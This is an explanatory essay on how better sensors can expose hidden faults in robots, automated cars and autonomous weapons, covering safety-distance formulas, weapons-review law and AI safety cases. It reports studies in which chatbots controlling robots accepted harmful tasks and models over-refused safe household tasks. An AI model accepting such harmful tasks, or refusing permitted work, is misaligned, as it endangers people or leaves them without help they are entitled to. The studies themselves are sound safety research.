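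Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 26 February, two days before the war on Iran began. He wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but his first objection to them was that "today, frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough". Anthropic had offered to work with the department to improve the systems' reliability, but the department had not accepted.

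This reason applies to the models of February 2026 and would have to be reassessed for each later model. It also doesn't specify what must become reliable. A model's overall error rate could fall a long way because it recognises vehicles better, even if it still gave the wrong answer whenever a military ambulance appeared. Someone who looked only at the overall rate could conclude that the objection no longer applied.

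Amodei gave two further reasons. Without proper oversight, such weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgment of trained soldiers, and they needed "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". He again limits the claim to "today", but someone would have to design these guardrails, since a better sensor would not supply them.

He objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, calling it incompatible with democratic values. More accurate surveillance would strengthen that objection.

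The restriction on weapons also did not cover target lists, because a person still approves the strikes. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude when the war began. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to a report that month by the technology site The Next Web.

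## Robots near people: safety distances and laboratory tests

The less precisely a factory robot's sensors locate people, the farther away the robot has to stop. Engineers impose this restraint deliberately, whereas poor sensing may restrain a weapon by accident.

In speed and separation monitoring, a scanner or camera measures the distance between the robot and the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before that distance becomes too short. ISO, the international standards body, published a formula for the minimum distance in 2016, in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. In 2025, ISO made the formula a binding part of ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot installations (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026, *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*).

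### How far away the robot has to stop

Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, give the formula as

S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr,

where S is the shortest distance allowed between a person and any moving hazardous part of the robot. The other terms are:

- Sh, the distance the person can cover while the robot reacts and stops;
- Sr, the distance the robot travels before it starts to brake;
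- Ss, the distance it travels while braking;
- C, how far a hand or other body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it;
- Zd, the uncertainty in the person's measured position;
- Zr, the uncertainty in the robot's own position.

If the sensor doesn't monitor how fast the person is moving, engineers assume 1.6 m/s, a brisk walk.

Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 m/s and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. A new sensor cuts its reaction time from 0.5 to 0.1 seconds and reduces the sum of C and Zd from 0.60 to 0.15 metres.

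| Term | Old sensor | New sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Sh | 1.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.28 m | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
| Sr | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 m | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| Ss | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C + Zd | 0.60 m | 0.15 m |
| Zr | 0.02 m | 0.02 m |
| S | 2.55 m | 1.06 m |

People can now work 1.49 metres closer to the moving arm, although the arm, its tool and its task have not changed. The faster reaction accounts for 1.04 metres of the difference and the greater precision for the rest.

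The factory could instead keep people at 2.55 metres and run the arm faster. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) rearranges a version of the formula to give the highest speed allowed at each distance. With the new sensor and the same braking strength, the arm could move at about 2.4 m/s. If the brakes then failed, it would hit someone with 5.6 times as much energy as before. The factory can use the formula to calculate how much closer or faster the robot may work with a better sensor.

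A sensor must be faster in the worst case to justify this reduction. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* points out that the reaction times and uncertainties must cover the slowest software run and possible hardware faults. Some published distances look too short for other reasons. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 metres, before adding C and Zd, for an arm that moves at 5 m/s, reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100 milliseconds. The calculation allows 50 millimetres for braking, but an arm that slowed steadily from that speed would need 250 millimetres, which would raise the distance to about 0.44 metres.

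### What the lost distance may have covered

The shorter distance is safe if every number in the formula is right. A longer one can hide a wrong number.

Suppose the arm carries a spinning blade that takes 0.6 seconds to stop, but the engineer entered only the arm's stopping time of 0.3 seconds. A person walks towards the arm from the edge of the old 2.55-metre zone, and the sensor has located them exactly. The arm moves 0.65 metres closer before it stops, so the person reaches it after about 1.2 seconds, just after the blade stops at 1.1 seconds. With the new sensor, the person starts 1.06 metres away and reaches the blade after about 0.5 seconds, while it still has 0.2 seconds left to spin. The stopping time was also wrong with the old sensor, but the extra distance allowed for that sensor's imprecision had usually made up for the error.

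ISO 10218-2 addresses such hazards outside the distance formula. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition lists hazards specific to grippers and other tools, and gives detailed guidance on designing these tools. It also has separate rules for robots that are allowed to touch people, with pressure and force limits for 29 regions of the body. An engineer who works through the whole standard should therefore identify the blade as a hazard, but one who fits a new sensor and recalculates only the distance may miss it.

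A wrong guess about a person's intentions could cause similar trouble. If the new sensor tracks someone moving at 0.4 m/s and the engineer uses that speed instead of 1.6 m/s, the safety distance falls again, from 1.06 to 0.58 metres. If the person then turns and walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, they cover 0.48 metres more than the calculation allowed. The measurement was correct, but the engineer should also have allowed for how quickly a person can change speed.

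More detailed sensing can also depend on assumptions that a cruder sensor does not need. Factories often use scanners that stop the robot when any sufficiently large object enters a zone. In a laboratory trial, Svarny and colleagues used a depth camera and software that locates parts of the body. Their best-performing arrangement let the arm run at up to 1 m/s, slowed it to 0.42 m/s when the operator came near, and stopped it only for the operator's head. However, the software discarded uncertain detections, the distance calculation ignored the legs, and the setup relied on the operator behaving normally. Svarny and colleagues state that the setup was not certified for safety use.

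*Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* proposes distinguishing people from machines so that robots lose less time to passing vehicles. A scanner that can't tell them apart stops for both, which protects a person whom better software might mistake for a cart. That accident would come from a recognition error, not from an old rule that took effect because sensing improved.

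*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) proposes new zones based on records of where people stand. It compares them with the old zones on cost, cycle time and use of space, none of which would show whether a blade stops too slowly.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

ISO 10218-2 does not cover places where the public or "non-working adults have access" (ISO, 2025). A delivery robot in a station therefore needs other rules. If it moved only when it had a clear metre around it, it might never cross the station.

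Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause described the "freezing robot problem" in 2010. A robot in a dense crowd predicts where everyone will walk, finds every path blocked and stops. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that one cause is growing uncertainty about where people will be. Their possible positions soon cover the whole floor. Better predictions would help with this cause.

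But the robot can still freeze even if it knows exactly where each person is going. People in a crowd make room for one another. Someone walking towards a row of people half a metre apart keeps going because the others will turn their shoulders to let him through. A planner that treats their paths as fixed finds no gap wide enough, however accurately it predicts those paths.

Better perception therefore doesn't always get a cautious robot moving. The frozen robot needs a model of how people will respond to it, which introduces a new risk because the model may predict that someone looking at a phone will step aside when they won't. Freezing can accidentally prevent that collision, but a stationary robot can also block an exit or trip someone.

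Later methods mostly try to route the robot so that it doesn't freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts pedestrians' paths, marks the area where the robot would probably freeze and sends it around the edge. This reduced freezing by more than 80% in difficult scenarios. *CoMet* (2021) marks a separate area for each group of people and estimates how cohesive each group is. If the robot can't find a way around, it goes through the least cohesive group. A robot that froze would never use that rule, so engineers need to test the rule with people who don't make way.

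### Recognising a danger and causing it anyway

Many newer robots use a language or vision-language model to interpret instructions and choose actions. Researchers can test the model's choices separately from its perception by describing the scene in words, much as they test driving planners by giving them the true positions of other cars.

Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, told four chatbots that they controlled a robot and would receive accurate descriptions from its vision system. The chatbots rated 31 harmful tasks as acceptable or unacceptable. Microsoft's Copilot accepted one, Google's Gemini three, ChatGPT eight and HuggingChat ten. All four accepted a task that involved taking away a disabled person's mobility aid. All four rejected a task described as "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction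 to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Better cameras would not have corrected these answers. But these were December 2023 versions of the chatbots, and each answered only once, without moving a real robot.

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test judgment about everyday dangers. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, which used situations generated from sources that included hospital injury reports and pictures of homes and offices. A model had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable in each situation. The highest rate of agreement with human judges was 84.3%, achieved by a model given a written list of rules to follow.

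In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could recognise a danger separately from whether they could judge what to do about it. Across 319 written scenarios, three leading models picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. But the top models were right only 74% of the time when judging whether a proposed action would reduce or increase the risk.

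GPT-5's accuracy at recognising risks was 40% lower on video than on text, and Claude Opus 4.1's was 27% lower. Better vision could close that gap without improving the models' judgment of actions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimate of the last moment at which a robot could prevent an injury was off by 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.2 metres, which is more than the safety distance with the new sensor in the factory example.

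Judging whether one action is safe is easier than planning a long sequence of safe actions. *CAPSafe* (Farag, Stoyanchev and colleagues, 2026) gave models complete written descriptions of homes containing an average of 12 hazards, such as a metal spoon in a microwave. Gemini 3 Pro recognised 99.2% of unsafe actions when it judged them one at a time, although it also rejected 22.7% of the safe ones. When it had to plan 243 household tasks, it completed 93.4% of them, but only 35.8% without a hazard. Giving it safety guidelines, examples of safe plans and a request to check its own work raised the hazard-free share to 78.2%. Some of the hazards were minor, such as a cupboard left open, so not every plan in the remaining 21.8% would injure someone.

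Newer models still have the same weakness. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,092 tasks with a single picture each and scored their answers in stages. Claude Opus 5.5, the best performer, chose the right kind of response, such as refusing or adding a precaution, in 72.6% of cases. In 69.6% it also identified the danger correctly, and in 56.1% it also proposed an adequate action. Its score therefore fell by 3 percentage points when it had to identify the danger and by another 13.5 when it had to handle it. On longer sequences that called for precautions, GPT-6 Astra handled the danger inadequately in 27.1% of the cases where it had chosen the right kind of response and named the right danger.

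Most of these models erred towards caution. Claude Opus 5.5 held back in 49.2% of the single-picture tasks it could safely have done as asked, and went straight ahead in 4.6% of those that needed a safeguard. Such caution can hide bad handling, because a robot that hands the job back to a human never carries out its poor plan. A developer who trains a model to hold back less should test its handling again.

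### When clumsiness looks like caution

In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) demonstrated something close to a masked fault on a real robot, although the limitation was poor motor skill rather than sensing. They designed pairs of tasks that needed the same movement but had different consequences, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. They then trained four robot-control models on only the safe tasks.

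Early in training, the simulated robots completed few tasks of either kind. As they improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones, although nobody had trained them to. By the end, a model called π0 completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the dangerous ones. On a real robot arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the baby, the figures were 46.0% and 39.6%.

The early robots' failures could easily have been mistaken for good judgment, so Chen and colleagues also recorded how often a robot reached the point just before harm. When the task was to push something into a power socket, a model called NORA completed it 34% of the time, against 36% for another model. But NORA reached the point just before harm 62% of the time, against 46% for the other. NORA completed the task less often because it was clumsier at the last step, rather than more careful.

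The experiment fits only part of the pattern, because the training altered the decision layer itself. But it shows that developers can fix the fault without making the machine clumsy again. After Chen and colleagues added examples of refusing to the training, the real arm completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the dangerous ones. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that looked or sounded alike, so the robots may have learned to recognise certain dangerous scenes without learning what makes them dangerous.

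### What injury records could show

None of these studies was designed to find injuries by robots after a sensor upgrade, so they don't show whether any have occurred. General injury records are unlikely to help because their entries are so short. Both ASIMOV benchmarks draw on an American system that collects about 500,000 injury reports a year from around 100 hospitals. A typical entry states that a 19-year-old man grabbed a hot flat iron. A similar entry about a robot might mention a crushed finger, but it would probably not mention a sensor that the factory had installed the month before. Jindal and colleagues also note that data on accidents caused by AI in the physical world are scarce.

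Factories could keep more useful records by saving each version of the instruction handbook. According to Hartmann and colleagues, ISO 10218-2 now requires the handbook to give stopping distances and the response times and settings of safety functions. It also requires checksums, short codes that change if someone alters a setting. After an accident, an investigator could compare the old and new versions to see whether an upgrade had shortened the safety distance, and whether the tool's stopping time was already wrong before the upgrade.

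Even complete records showing no injuries would leave room for doubt. If 1,000 robots ran for a year after an upgrade and injured nobody, the true rate could still be as high as about three injuries per 1,000 robots a year, at 95% confidence. The lack of injuries might also be because the engineers found the hidden faults when they recalculated the distances, or because the workers kept standing two and a half metres from the arm, as they always had.

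## What standards and weapons law require when a sensor changes

When a factory fits a faster scanner, its engineers recalculate how far people must stay from the robot. The rules for cars, weapons and general-purpose AI models are less specific. Most require some new analysis or testing after an important change, but they rarely require a specific review of the decision layer when perception improves, or a record of limitations that happen to prevent harm.

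### Standards for automated cars

ISO 21448 (2022), the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers harm that occurs when no part of the car has broken. It distinguishes technical limits, such as a camera dazzled by low sun, from gaps in the specification, such as a crossing rule that ignores the second lane. Either kind of weakness causes harm only when a "triggering condition" occurs. For the pavement robot with the faulty crossing rule, that condition would be a driver who gives way.

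Clause 7 of the standard covers the search for these weaknesses and their triggering conditions. Clause 8 covers redesign, for which better sensors are a common remedy. After a redesign, engineers return to the specification and hazard analysis in Clauses 5 and 6. An engineer who upgrades a sensor to remove a hazard therefore has to reconsider the whole function, including its decisions.

The standard also sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Before the upgrade, a driver giving way looks like a known and harmless scenario, because the robot waits. The upgrade makes the scenario hazardous, but the engineers will notice only if they recheck scenarios they have already classed as safe.

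ISO 21448 doesn't require the robot's engineers to record the old limitation as a safeguard. The standard counts a technical limit as an insufficiency if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or to a failure to deal with foreseeable misuse. The robot's inability to recognise a courteous driver contributes to neither. The engineers might still list it among the software's known limits, but probably as a cause of delay.

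UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous vehicles, comes closer to requiring such a record because it centres on the safety case. Developers have to support the assumptions behind their claims and identify which claims a change affects. If the robot stays out of traffic only because it can't recognise drivers who give way, that belongs in the safety case, but the developers have to discover it before they can record it.

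UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds. Suppose a company claims that its robots pull out in front of an approaching vehicle no more than once in 100,000 crossings. If it counts eight such events in the first 100,000 crossings after an upgrade, the claim is almost certainly false, even if nobody has had an accident. Such monitoring can reveal a masked fault, but only after the robots have started making the mistake in traffic.

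An independent assessor checks the safety case but may work for the same company. UL 4600 is a voluntary standard unless a regulator or contract makes it compulsory.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends car-safety standards to components that use machine learning. It covers training data, the safety argument for each component and measures after release, including monitoring. Safety requirements for a perception network are usually minimums, such as detecting a certain share of pedestrians at a certain distance. An improved network meets them more easily, but they don't limit what else it may detect, so meeting them doesn't show that the planner can handle what the network now recognises.

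### Approval of software updates

Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, such as Japan and the members of the European Union, approve a type of vehicle before manufacturers can sell it. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the manufacturer to manage safety throughout the vehicle's life and to monitor incidents on the road. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires the manufacturer to have a process for identifying which other systems depend on the one it is updating, and to record whether the update changes any function that matters to the approval. If it does, the approval authority can accept the change or require new tests.

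The duty to trace dependencies could lead a manufacturer that releases a new prediction model to re-examine the decision layer, because the planner uses the model's output. But Regulation 156 covers dependencies between systems, and a manufacturer could treat prediction and planning as parts of one automated driving system. It could then check the effects on steering and braking without testing an old rule about giving way, like the one behind Waymo's recall.

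The United States isn't part of this approval scheme. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, so Waymo didn't need federal approval for its new prediction method. GRVA has drafted a broader UN regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case and reports from vehicles in service.

### Testing a modified weapon

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

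Section 3 of the directive requires appropriate testing of any change made after a weapon's initial operational tests, "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". A new sensor therefore requires some testing, but the stated aim is to check whether the weapon has lost a protection. A camera that couldn't recognise ambulances was never a safety feature, so replacing it with a better one would not count as degrading one.

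The testing must also identify any new "operating states", meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status. The Pentagon's test director can order extra tests for each new or revised state, and a change in how the weapon moves between states may require new tests of the whole system. These requirements would catch an upgrade that added a night-attack mode, but they might miss the hypothetical weapon whose firing threshold was too low, because its software already had a "fire" state before the new sensor was added.

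A broader clause requires the military service that owns the weapon to watch for changes to its design or surroundings that call for more testing, to maintain enough confidence that it will still "avoid unintended engagements". The clause leaves the choice of tests open. After a sensor change, a careful tester would present the weapon with ambulances and buses, but a less careful one could check only that it finds more tanks.

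The directive states that minimising failures does not mean reaching "the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This is reasonable, since an army buys a weapon to use it, but it gives program managers a reason to replace a sensor that keeps a weapon from firing. The directive requires training on the weapon's limitations, so operators should learn what it can't recognise, but it doesn't require anyone to record which of those limitations have been protecting people.

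### When senior officials look again

Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and intended use, including its logic for selecting and engaging targets, account for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target.

A modified weapon needs a new review if it differs so much from the approved version that the old approval no longer covers it. The relevant differences are in its algorithms, missions, operating environments or targets, or in the countermeasures an enemy might use. Sensors are not listed, though a new recognition network is presumably a change of algorithm, and a thermal camera may let a daytime weapon operate in a new environment. A sharper camera that does the same job with the same software might not trigger a review,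 even though it could cause the software to score civilian buses above a firing threshold set for the old camera.

Before fielding, the officials must also verify that someone will monitor changes in "data inputs", which could include a new sensor's output. This requirement is the directive's most direct link between perception and later failures, but it applies only to weapons that go through the senior review.

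Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base against sudden or massed missile attacks. Patriot's automatic mode appears to qualify, so an improved Patriot radar would need testing but not a senior review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, but not the testing in Section 3. Congress has since passed a law on notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

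Software that only proposes targets to a person would at most be part of a "semi-autonomous" weapon, which is also exempt. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover any software that can itself select and engage targets, as well as the drones and missiles it commands. Under that definition, an army could not avoid the review by moving the decision from the drone to a server.

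These clauses may already be out of date. CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon has issued the update. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a revision that speeds up fielding or shortens testing. An annual review could help the rules keep up with better sensors, but shorter tests would reduce the chance of finding an old fault before a weapon enters service.

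Monitoring may also be weak in practice. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The Pentagon office that helps teach the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, a fault that appears only after an upgrade is hard to catch if nobody is monitoring the system by then.

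### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The requirement applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, but the article doesn't define how much an existing weapon must change to count as new.

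*A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommends reviewing an existing weapon after a modification that alters its function, and any weapon modified after it has been reviewed. A seeker that lets a missile choose its own target plainly alters the missile's function. A sharper camera may not, but it would still modify a weapon that has already been reviewed. Under the guide, a sensor upgrade can therefore call for a new review even if the firing rules stay the same. However, the guide is advice, and states can set a higher threshold.

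The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review for the intended "modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It doesn't limit this requirement to the list of substantial differences that governs the senior review, so more changes require a legal review than require a return to the three officials.

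A lawyer can assess only the behaviour that engineers describe. If the engineers report that a new camera identifies tanks more accurately, the lawyer may reasonably conclude that the weapon has become better at distinguishing soldiers from civilians. To find a fault that the old camera's limits had masked, the lawyer would need test results for the things that camera missed. Each state reviews its own weapons and usually keeps the results secret, so outsiders rarely know whether anyone asked for such tests.

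### The talks in Geneva

A group of government experts has been drafting possible international rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons. The group's draft of 18 December 2025, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), comes closer than Article 36 to covering perception upgrades. It states that countries should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on the effects they expect it to have.

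Identification is a perception task, so a large improvement in recognition would seem to qualify even if the rules for attacking stayed the same. The review would cover compliance with the law of war as a whole, so it could include the decision layer, although the draft doesn't require a separate test of that layer.

The draft also recommends that states ensure commanders and operators understand each weapon's "capabilities and limitations", partly through realistic simulations. This could document a sensor's failures, but it wouldn't necessarily show which failures had kept a bad rule from running.

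By July 2026 the governmental experts had turned their draft into a report. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the report as a basis for treaty negotiations. The working paper highlighted requirements that weapons be tested in realistic and variable environments, and that they identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way. A weapon whose behaviour could be safely predicted only because it recognised very little would need new evidence after an upgrade.

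Earlier drafts would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, and the ICRC objected when that restriction was removed. It gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A better camera may recognise the bus every time and still not show who is inside. The restriction would protect the bus however good the camera became. If a weapon doesn't attack buses only because it can't recognise them, an upgrade that lets it recognise them removes that protection. The ICRC also proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people.

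Castellanos-Jankiewicz points to another gap in the experts' report. The report covers human control before and during deployment, but when jamming cuts a drone's link, people control it only through what they entered before launch. Better onboard recognition makes flying without a link more practical, so the quality of the rules loaded before launch matters more as sensors improve.

The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Its 128 member countries agreed to spend the next two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries had objected to "negotiate", and every decision needed consensus. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from the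 United States and Russia. The conference president, Julien Thoni, expects the work to establish which weapons states can forbid and which they can regulate. Until states adopt a binding instrument, the clause on modified weapons remains a recommendation in a draft.

### Safe because it can't

Developers of general-purpose AI models sometimes rely openly on a limitation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four ways to argue that an AI system is safe: it is unable to cause a catastrophe (an "inability" argument), outside controls would stop it, it is trustworthy despite having the ability, or credible AI advisers judge it safe.

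*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) sets out a structure for a safety case, using cyberattacks as the example. The developer first identifies ways a model could help an attacker and derives test tasks from them. It then chooses the test conditions, such as the tools available to the model, and argues from the results that the model lacks dangerous abilities. The argument fails if the tasks leave out an important kind of attack or if the testers don't draw out the model's full ability.

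The developer has named, measured and relied on this limitation, so it is not an accidental constraint. But the argument doesn't show what the model would do if it gained the ability. Engineers could say that a weapon won't attack ambulances because it can't recognise them. That might be true, but it would be no evidence about the weapon's rule for ambulances.

An inability argument therefore needs an expiry condition. Let *c* be the model's measured score on the test tasks and *d* the score at which it would become dangerous. Let *e* be the most that the tests could have underestimated it and *g* the fastest plausible monthly gain from new tools or better ways of using the model. The argument holds for at most

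*T* = (*d* − *c* − *e*) / *g* months.

Suppose the model scores 20%, that score could be 10 points too low, the danger level is 50%, and the score could rise by five points a month. Then *T* = (50 − 20 − 10) / 5 = 4 months. These numbers are invented, and real danger levels are much harder to set. The argument should end immediately, whatever the date, if a new version of the model or a powerful new tool appears, because either could use up the whole margin in a day. Clymer and colleagues recommend monitoring safety cases continuously and withdrawing them quickly when new evidence undermines them.

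Once the argument no longer holds, further capability tests may show only that the model can now do the harmful thing. The developer then needs evidence about outside controls or about how the model behaves when it has the ability, and should gather it before the model's limits disappear.

### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Trigger | What to repeat | Who checks | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
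| ISO 21448 | Redesign to reduce a hazard | Specification and hazard analysis | Developer | Scenarios already classed as harmless |
| UL 4600 | Change that affects a safety claim | Affected parts of the safety case | Independent assessor, possibly in-house | Assumptions nobody has noticed |
| UN Regulation 156 | Software update | Check of dependencies, and tests if the authority requires them | Manufacturer and approval authority | Dependencies within one driving system |
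| Directive 3000.09, testing | Any change after initial operational tests | Appropriate tests | Military service and Pentagon test director | Focus on lost safety features |
| Directive 3000.09, senior review | Substantial change in algorithms, missions, environments, targets or countermeasures | Approval before development and fielding | Three senior officials | Sensors not listed; exemptions and waivers |
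| Article 36, on the ICRC's reading | New or modified weapon | Legal review | The state itself | Depends on what engineers report |
| Experts' draft of December 2025 | Significant effect on targeting functions | Review under the law of war | The state itself | Not binding |
| Inability argument | New model, new tools or expiry date | Capability tests | Developer | Behaviour once the ability arrives |

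Thresholds such as "substantial" and "significant" are useful because a company that revises its perception software every few weeks can't repeat every test each time. Requiring it to do so might delay updates that save lives. But the developer is usually the first to judge whether a change is significant, and an engineer who expects a better sensor to make the machine safer has little reason to report it as a new source of risk.

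## How to write a safety case that does not rely on poor sensing

It is easier to decide whether a sensor change needs new tests if the safety case already records what keeps the machine from doing harm, and which of those protections a better sensor would remove. A developer can build such a safety case in seven steps:

1. List every limit that now prevents harm.
2. Mark the limits that qualify as designed safeguards.
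3. Test the decision layer with perfect perception and with the planned sensor.
4. Repair the faults this reveals, and replace any accidental constraint the machine still needs with an explicit policy limit.
5. Name the upgrades that reopen the argument.
6. Release the upgrade in stages.
7. Monitor the assumptions that remain.

Most of these steps have precedents in chemical plants, aviation or research on self-driving cars. An invented weapon shows how they fit together.

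### A base-defence system gets a better radar

Suppose an air base has an automatic weapon that shoots down attacking drones. Its radar detects drones up to 400 metres away. Each day, three harmless drones appear over every square kilometre, and the weapon wrongly engages 1% of those it detects. If the radar's range is *R* kilometres, the expected number of wrong engagements per day is

E = π*R*² × 3 × 0.01.

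The claim in the safety case is that the weapon will engage a harmless drone no more than once in 60 days on average. The weapon meets this limit with the old radar, but then the base buys a radar with twice the range.

| | Old radar | New radar |
|---|---|---|
| Detection radius | 400 m | 800 m |
| Area covered | 0.50 km² | 2.01 km² |
| Harmless drones detected per day | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Average time between wrong engagements | 66 days | 17 days |

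The weapon judges each drone as accurately as before, but it now breaks the claim because it judges four times as many. The claim had depended on the radar's short range, and nobody had written that down. (The fourfold increase applies to drones that take off and land locally. The number of drones crossing the area in straight lines would only double, because it depends on the circle's width.)

The software also contains an old rule, copied from another product, to fire at any drone that flies steadily towards the base for 60 seconds. Its author forgot to exempt delivery drones that have permission to cross the base. These drones fly at 10 metres per second. The old radar detected them 40 seconds before they reached the base, so they never triggered the rule. The new radar detects them 80 seconds before they arrive, so the weapon shoots at them after 60 seconds, when they are 200 metres from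 the base.

The missing exemption is a masked fault that fits all three questions. The rise in other errors fits only partly, because the weapon was already making those errors.

### Listing what prevents harm

Engineers at refineries and chemical plants often look for the causes of an accident before they consider what protects against it. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, a British report that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, describes a "demand tree" for this purpose. The analyst writes the dangerous event at the top of a page and repeatedly asks how it could happen in every operating mode, including start-up and maintenance. Leaving alarms and interlocks off the tree helps the analyst find causes that nothing protects against.

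The base's engineers would write "the weapon fires at a harmless drone" at the top. They would leave out both the safeguards and the radar's limits. One branch would be a delivery drone that approaches for 60 seconds. When they then asked what prevents this today, they would find that the radar never tracks such a drone for long enough.

Whoever writes the safety case could also start from the sensor's known weaknesses, such as poor night vision or a failure to recognise ambulances. For each one, they would ask what the machine would do if the weakness disappeared.

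Engineers may be unable to list every hidden constraint. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, accepts that no process is perfect but still treats a complete list of critical assumptions as the goal. She recommends asking whether an assumption could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, because engineers often dismiss a danger after guessing that it is unlikely. The assumption that the radar will never detect anything beyond 400 metres could plausibly fail, since someone will probably replace the radar.

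The later steps also reduce the harm from an incomplete list. Comparing how the machine acts with the old sensors and with the new ones can reveal a constraint that nobody listed, and a policy limit can contain some of the harm if the comparison misses it.

### Which limits count as safeguards

A list of everything that prevents harm will include luck as well as real safeguards. The process industry separates the two with layers of protection analysis (LOPA), in which engineers credit only barriers that meet set criteria. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a consultancy's guide, requires a barrier to be effective, independent and auditable at a minimum. The barrier must also be dependable enough to deliver the risk reduction engineers claim for it.

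According to the fuel-storage report, an effective barrier must be able to detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time. A radar that fails to detect a drone does none of these. An independent barrier can't share a component, such as a sensor or an operator, with another barrier or with whatever started the accident. Staff must be able to check that an auditable barrier still works.

| What prevents a wrong shot at the base | Does it count as a safeguard? |
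|---|---|
| The radar's 400-metre range | No. It takes no protective action, and an upgrade removes it. |
| An operator who can cancel a shot but sees only the radar display | No. The operator and the weapon share the radar's errors. |
| An operator who must approve each shot using a separate camera | Yes, if drills show that there is enough time to decide. |
| Wind that keeps hobby drones on the ground | No. Engineers may include its probability in the calculation if records support it. |

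Suppose the operator with the separate camera stops nine wrong engagements in ten. With the old radar, the average time between wrong engagements would grow from 66 days to 660. An operator who saw only the radar's mistaken label might stop almost none, so the engineers should claim no improvement for that design.

Wind also affects risk at fuel depots, and the Buncefield explosion happened in calm, stable weather. The fuel-storage report treats weather as a "conditional modifier" instead of a protection layer. Analysts may count its probability, but only under the same principles of independence, effectiveness and auditability that apply to protection layers. A safety case could in theory treat a perception limit similarly, but it would have to set the limit's probability to zero on the day the upgrade removed it.

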